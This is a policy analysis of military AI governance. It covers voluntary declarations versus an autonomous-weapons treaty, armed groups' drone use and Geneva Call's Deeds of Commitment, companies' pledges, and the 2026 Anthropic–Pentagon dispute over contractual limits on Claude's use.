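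Another objection is that conduct alone does not reveal a standard. Armies break rules they still accept, so Finnemore and Sikkink look at how governments justify their conduct. Governments would have no reason to explain a breach if nobody thought the rule existed. This test gives mixed results for AI-assisted targeting. The Israeli military denied the reports of 20-second approvals rather than arguing that 20 seconds was enough, which suggests that the older standard still had some influence. But American officials openly praised the speed of their AI tools in the Iran war.

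Another objection is that practice makes customary law only when states follow it because they believe the law permits or requires it, so a crew's routine cannot by itself change the law. Bode and Huelss can accept this because their claim is about what people regard as appropriate, which can change long before the law does.

Their argument explains well why governments can keep agreeing on "human control" while humans exercise less of it. It is harder to show how much of this decline is due to practice, because faster missiles would have pushed armies towards automation whatever anyone thought appropriate. Better evidence would come from officials who defend a new system by pointing to an old one, or from successive manuals for the same type of weapon, though governments keep most of those manuals secret.

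### Do voluntary commitments help or hinder a treaty?

An official of Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine a treaty. Lauren Kahn, in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, thought instead that the Declaration could offer a practical path to a binding agreement because it contained commitments that everyone could accept.

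The campaign's suspicion was reasonable in 2023. The United States was promoting voluntary principles while opposing a treaty, and a government that had signed the principles could tell critics it was already acting. But later events count against the idea that the Declaration kept the United States from accepting a treaty. By 2026 it had abandoned the voluntary process too, yet it opposed binding rules at least as firmly as before.

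Signing voluntary texts did not satisfy the treaty's supporters. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven governments leading the campaign for a protocol, also endorsed the A Coruña document. Governments between the treaty's supporters and opponents are more likely to accept voluntary principles as a substitute. In 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain joined the United States in proposing articles for the Geneva talks that mainly restated existing law. Voluntary principles may make that position easier to defend at home, though there is no sign that any of the six would otherwise have backed a treaty.

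Kahn's hope has not come true either. The principles could still help negotiators by giving them tested wording on training, records and defined uses. They also cover software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably miss. But they do not address what armies must never build or do, the question that divides governments in Geneva, so fifty governments can agree to test their weapons properly without getting any closer to an answer.

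The treaty effort may also take diplomats' time away from the voluntary one. Before the A Coruña summit, Just Security predicted that many states would want to pursue a treaty in the General Assembly if the Geneva group failed to get a full negotiating mandate. It expected that those states would then be unlikely to agree to another formal process on military AI in general.

Some earlier voluntary texts have become treaties, while others have stayed voluntary. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space, and just over three years later states signed the Outer Space Treaty, which included most of those principles. The Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles, from 2002, has more than 140 members and is still voluntary. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the space principles from the start, whereas China, Iran and North Korea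 never joined the missile code. Military AI now looks more like the missile case, since none of the United States, China and Russia supports the A Coruña document.

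## Do armed groups and companies adopt the same principles?

Governments wrote the voluntary principles on military AI, but armed groups fly many of the world's armed drones, and companies make the software that armies want. Dozens of armed groups have promised in writing to give up landmines and to let outsiders check that they have. None appears to have made a similar promise about drones. Some companies have set limits on military use that are stricter than the law, but they may lose sales to less strict competitors.

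### Armed groups with drones

The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research organisation in Sydney, counted 91 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack in 2023, up from six in 2018. The number is probably higher now, because small attack drones have become cheaper and easier to buy. The Houthis in Yemen have used long-range drones of Iranian design against ships in the Red Sea. Resistance groups in Myanmar, jihadists in the Sahel, guerrillas in Colombia and drug cartels in Mexico mostly adapt commercial drones to drop explosives or crash into targets. The *Joint Civil Society Statement on Armed Drones* (2025), which the Dutch peace organisation PAX read out at the UN for 19 civil society groups, warned that armed groups as well as states increasingly use drones to terrorise civilians.

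A person steers nearly all of these drones, but the ICRC expects autonomous weapons to reach armed groups and criminal organisations too. Targeting software costs almost nothing to copy, so export controls would be even less effective at keeping it from these groups than they have been with airframes and motors.

### Why the law binds groups that cannot sign it

Only states can join most treaties, but Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions binds "each Party to the conflict" in a civil war. Customary law adds the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Safeguarding Health in Conflict's *Engaging Armed Non-State Actors in Protecting Health in Conflict* (2018) notes that armed groups may not understand these rules.

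Lawyers usually say that treaties bind armed groups because a state's consent to a treaty binds everyone on its territory, as its other laws do. Rebels who reject that state's authority have little reason to accept this. Some lawyers argue instead that a group organised enough to fight a war and govern people takes on duties along with that power. Courts can try individual fighters for war crimes whatever rules their group has accepted.

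Rebels have less legal incentive than soldiers to follow the laws of war. A government cannot try a captured soldier merely for fighting if he followed the rules, but it can prosecute a rebel for taking up arms even if he harmed no civilians.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could cover armed groups. In 2001 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) extended its existing protocols to both sides in civil wars, for states that accept the change. A new protocol could do the same. The landmine treaty, by contrast, binds only states, which must punish anyone who uses mines on their territory, so it gave armed groups no way to accept the ban themselves.

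### Geneva Call's Deed of Commitment

In 2000, Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, began offering armed groups a document of their own to sign. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains the procedure.

1. Geneva Call talks with the group, usually for a long time, and the group often revises its code of conduct. To qualify, the group must have a chain of command that carries orders to every level, and it must give Geneva Call's staff free access to the territory it controls.
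2. The group's political and military leaders sign the Deed, which they cannot amend. Geneva Call countersigns, and the canton of Geneva signs and keeps a copy. The signature does not change the group's legal status.
3. The group agrees a plan with exact dates, for example for issuing orders to its fighters or training them.
4. The group reports on its progress and cooperates with Geneva Call's checks.
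5. If someone alleges a breach, Geneva Call investigates and raises the matter with the leaders in confidence. If it confirms the breach, it asks for a remedy. In the most serious cases it could publish the violations, suspend contact or repudiate the Deed.

Geneva Call says it has never had to take that last step. Its signatories may have corrected their breaches, or the organisation may be reluctant to use a penalty that would end its access.

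The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army became the first signatory of the Deed on landmines in 2001. By November 2010, 41 groups had signed it and "substantially complied", according to Geneva Call (2010). Geneva Call's *About us* reports that the organization had worked with more than 120 groups by January 2019, and that more than 60 of them had signed at least one Deed. By then, the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed its entire stockpile of 20,493 mines.

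Geneva Call checks whether armed groups keep their promises, but only to a limited extent. In 2002 it sent its first verification mission, to the Philippines, to check whether the Moro Islamic Liberation Front was complying. In 2014 it brought together 35 armed groups from 14 countries, partly to review how signatories were carrying out their promises (Geneva Call's *35 armed movements adopt a declaration to better protect civilians* (2014)). A progress report in Agenda for Humanity's *Respect and protect civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of hostilities* lists just three field monitoring visits, alongside training for 1,298 members of 29 groups.

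Most of the compliance figures come from Geneva Call itself, and its conditions for signing favor groups that were already disciplined and willing to receive visitors. The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence because nobody can lay those mines now, but they do not show how many groups would have given up mines without signing.

Many other groups still use mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports use by armed groups in ten countries that belong to the landmine treaty, as well as in India, Myanmar and Pakistan. The ten are Colombia and nine countries in or near the Sahel, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That total includes casualties from mines laid by armies, so it is weak evidence of whether the Deeds work.

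### A Deed for drones?

Geneva Call's five Deeds cover landmines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation, and none is about drones or autonomous weapons. The Deed on health care forbids attacks on hospitals, which would include drone attacks. According to Agenda for Humanity, Geneva Call has also pledged to encourage armed groups not to use explosive weapons in densely populated areas. Avoiding these weapons there would rule out many drone strikes, but no armed group has made that promise itself.

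A ban on owning armed drones would be much harder to monitor than a ban on mines. Monitors can count mines and watch a group destroy them, but the same quadcopter can film a road or carry a grenade. A Deed could more realistically list places that the group will not attack and require a person to choose every target. Armed groups often publish videos of their strikes as propaganda, which would give monitors some evidence, though groups are unlikely to publish strikes that break their promises.

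Drones are also more useful to these groups than mines are. Many of them will never have any aircraft other than a few dozen quadcopters. A group that gave up its drones would still face the government's jets and helicopters.

### What moves a group to comply

Groups that hope to govern one day have reason to look responsible to foreign governments. Hyeran Jo's *Compliant Rebels* (2015) found that armed groups seeking legitimacy were more likely to comply with international law. The Polisario Front fits this pattern. In 2015 it used a rarely available clause for liberation movements to formally accept the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I. A Deed confers no legal status, but a group's leaders sign it in the room where states adopted the first Geneva Convention, which appeals to a movement that wants to be taken seriously.

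An armed group that relies on local farmers for food and recruits also has a reason for restraint, since it loses both when its weapons maim the farmers. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), Jeremy Weinstein compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru and argued that those with money from natural resources or foreign sponsors tended to attract opportunists and treat civilians worse. Drones may weaken the effect of local support, because a group can use them to hit a distant town that it doesn't rely on for food or shelter.

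Reciprocity is harder to arrange in a civil war than between two armies, since the sides rarely have the same weapons. An agreement to spare certain targets is more plausible than one to restrict weapons. An armed group might spare power stations if the government stops bombing its clinics, and each side could quickly see whether the other was keeping its word.

These incentives have little effect on a group with a generous foreign supplier, a cartel funded by drug money, or a movement like Islamic State that rejects the international order altogether. Loose networks fail Geneva Call's first condition because nobody can give orders to all their fighters. Governments also obstruct contact with groups they call terrorist. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that makes it a crime even to train such groups to use international law peacefully.

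Sudan shows that a signed commitment may do little to protect civilians. In May 2023 the Rapid Support Forces and the army signed a declaration in Jeddah promising to protect civilians. The UN has since attributed drone strikes on markets and hospitals to both sides. The declaration had no working system to check compliance. Both sides have also received weapons from abroad, so neither depended much on the goodwill of the people it was hitting.

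Suppliers can sometimes restrict armed groups that will not commit to any rules. In 2017 DJI changed its software to stop its drones flying over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using them, but users with some technical skill could bypass the restriction. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept getting its drones through resellers.

### What companies have promised

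In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence. The signatories gave up little by making the pledge, because they mainly sell to factories, warehouses and researchers. Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared at a trade show with a rifle on its back a year earlier, did not sign. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with an armed robot dog that looked like a model made by Unitree, one of the six signatories. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. That could be true even if the robot was Unitree's, because anyone who buys a robot can attach a gun to it.

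In 2018, after staff protests led it to leave Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on goals including national security. Google's new principles refer to human oversight and international law but do not rule out any type of weapon.

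| | Robot makers, 2022 | Google, 2018 | Anthropic's military terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ruled out | Arming general-purpose robots | AI for weapons and some surveillance | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| Form | Open letter | Company policy | Contract |
| Who could drop it | Each company | Google | Anthropic, by agreeing to a new contract |
| What happened | Still in place, but buyers can ignore it | Google withdrew it in 2025 | The Pentagon rejected it and excluded the company in 2026 |

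A promise in a contract binds the customer, which an open letter cannot do. It also gives the customer a reason to oppose the promise.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the Pentagon came to disagree over the terms of use, and most of its account is undisputed. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

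On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

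Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

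The same official, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had given the department's reasons two days earlier. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, that its terms would restrict the military more than the law does, and that it wanted a role in approving operations. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that an executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

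The evidence for the first reason was weak. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The claim about an approval role rested mainly on a meeting where, according to Michael, Anthropic said the department would have to call the company to get an exception to either limit.

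Anthropic sued under two laws in two courts and got opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August: the government had punished the company for its speech | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
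| Effect | Set aside the designation under this law, along with the wider bans | The military may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

The rulings can stand together, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

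Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but barred its software from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. That condition is weaker than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon writes the policy and is revising it. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety arrangements were "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their own names, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations.

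### Should a supplier set limits?

The government has a serious argument about authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026)). Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer planning an attack would have to follow several companies' ethical rules as well as the law.

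A government lawyer also told the appeals court that Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" and that its software might contain limits the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses. The appeals court added that the military will need new versions of any model, and that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. This argument is stronger than the one about hidden limits, although it applies to every AI company, including those that accept all lawful uses.

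Anthropic bases its case partly on what it knows about its product. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Manufacturers routinely state the conditions in which a product is safe to use, and a customer who ignores them takes a known risk. A limit based on reliability should lapse if tests show that the model has become reliable enough.

The limit on surveillance has a different basis. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the law should be, and engineers have no special authority on that question. A company may still refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* noted in March that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using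 Claude and find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. The lawsuits were about the further penalties and left open who should set such limits.

A limit in a contract is also hard to enforce. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it would have had to learn of a breach from a contractor, a leak or the news. The fear of a veto therefore looks exaggerated, but the limits also protected people less than the public argument suggested.

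### The suppliers' own dilemma

Companies that want limits face much the same collective-action problem as states. Suppose two equally good AI companies compete for a contract worth 10, and each values a limit on the AI's use at 3. If both insist on the limit, the government accepts it and splits the contract, so each gets 5 + 3 = 8. If only one insists, the other gets the whole contract, worth 10.

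| | B insists on the limit | B accepts all lawful uses |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on the limit** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A accepts all lawful uses** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies accept all lawful uses and each gets 5 instead of the 8 it would get if both kept the limit. If contracts come up regularly and both companies would drop the limit for good once either did, they can both keep it as long as each values the next contract at least (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4 times as much as the current one. With ten companies, each gets only 1 + 3 = 4 when all keep the limit, while a company that drops it alone still gets 10, so the threshold rises to (10 − 4) / (10 − 1) = 0.67.

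If the government penalises every company that insists on a limit, and the penalty lowers each one's payoff by more than 3, the companies are worse off holding out together than giving in together, and the game becomes deadlock. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, said Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic's designation may therefore affect other suppliers' terms more than its own.

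A company may still refuse alone if it cares enough about keeping its product out of a particular use. In the example, it would refuse if it valued this at more than 5. That would explain Anthropic's choice, since the company said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But such a refusal may not change what the army does. Maven, for example, went on to help select targets in Iran without Google.

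### When a refusal does more

A company's refusal has more effect when the army's alternatives are poor. Suppose the best model is worth 10 to an army and a limit on its use reduces that value by 2. The army will switch if a rival's unrestricted model is worth 9, but should accept the limit if the rival's is worth only 7. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the government kept discussing Anthropic's next model, Mythos, after the ban, so the company clearly had some leverage. It was not enough, perhaps because the Pentagon was also considering the precedent. A company can also lose its technical lead, and the leverage it provides, within months.

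SpaceX had more leverage in Ukraine, where no other satellite network could replace its Starlink service. In February 2023 it said it had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using Starlink to control drones. Elon Musk, its chief executive, later said he had refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. These limits affected military operations, whereas Anthropic's may never have. They also show why governments fear depending on a single supplier, since one businessman's decision could determine which attacks an army can make.

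A refusal by staff can be more effective if employees of several suppliers join it. Google's employees could end Google's part in Maven but not Palantir's. If researchers at every leading company refused to work on a particular use, the government would have to look for people with rarer skills or settle for a worse product. The brief from employees of OpenAI and Google shows some sympathy between staff at different companies, though there is no sign that it changed either company's contracts.

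Sales to customers outside the military can make up for part of a lost contract, though a company that sells mainly to armies would not have this option. In April the appeals court cited evidence that Anthropic may have gained financially from its refusal, including Amodei's remark to staff that the company's app had risen to second place in the app store (The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)). But Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, so the overall effect is unclear.

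Military buyers could do the most by requiring every supplier to accept the same limit. A company would then not lose a sale by accepting it. NATO members already share principles on AI and buy from many of the same firms, so they could make one of those principles a standard contract term.
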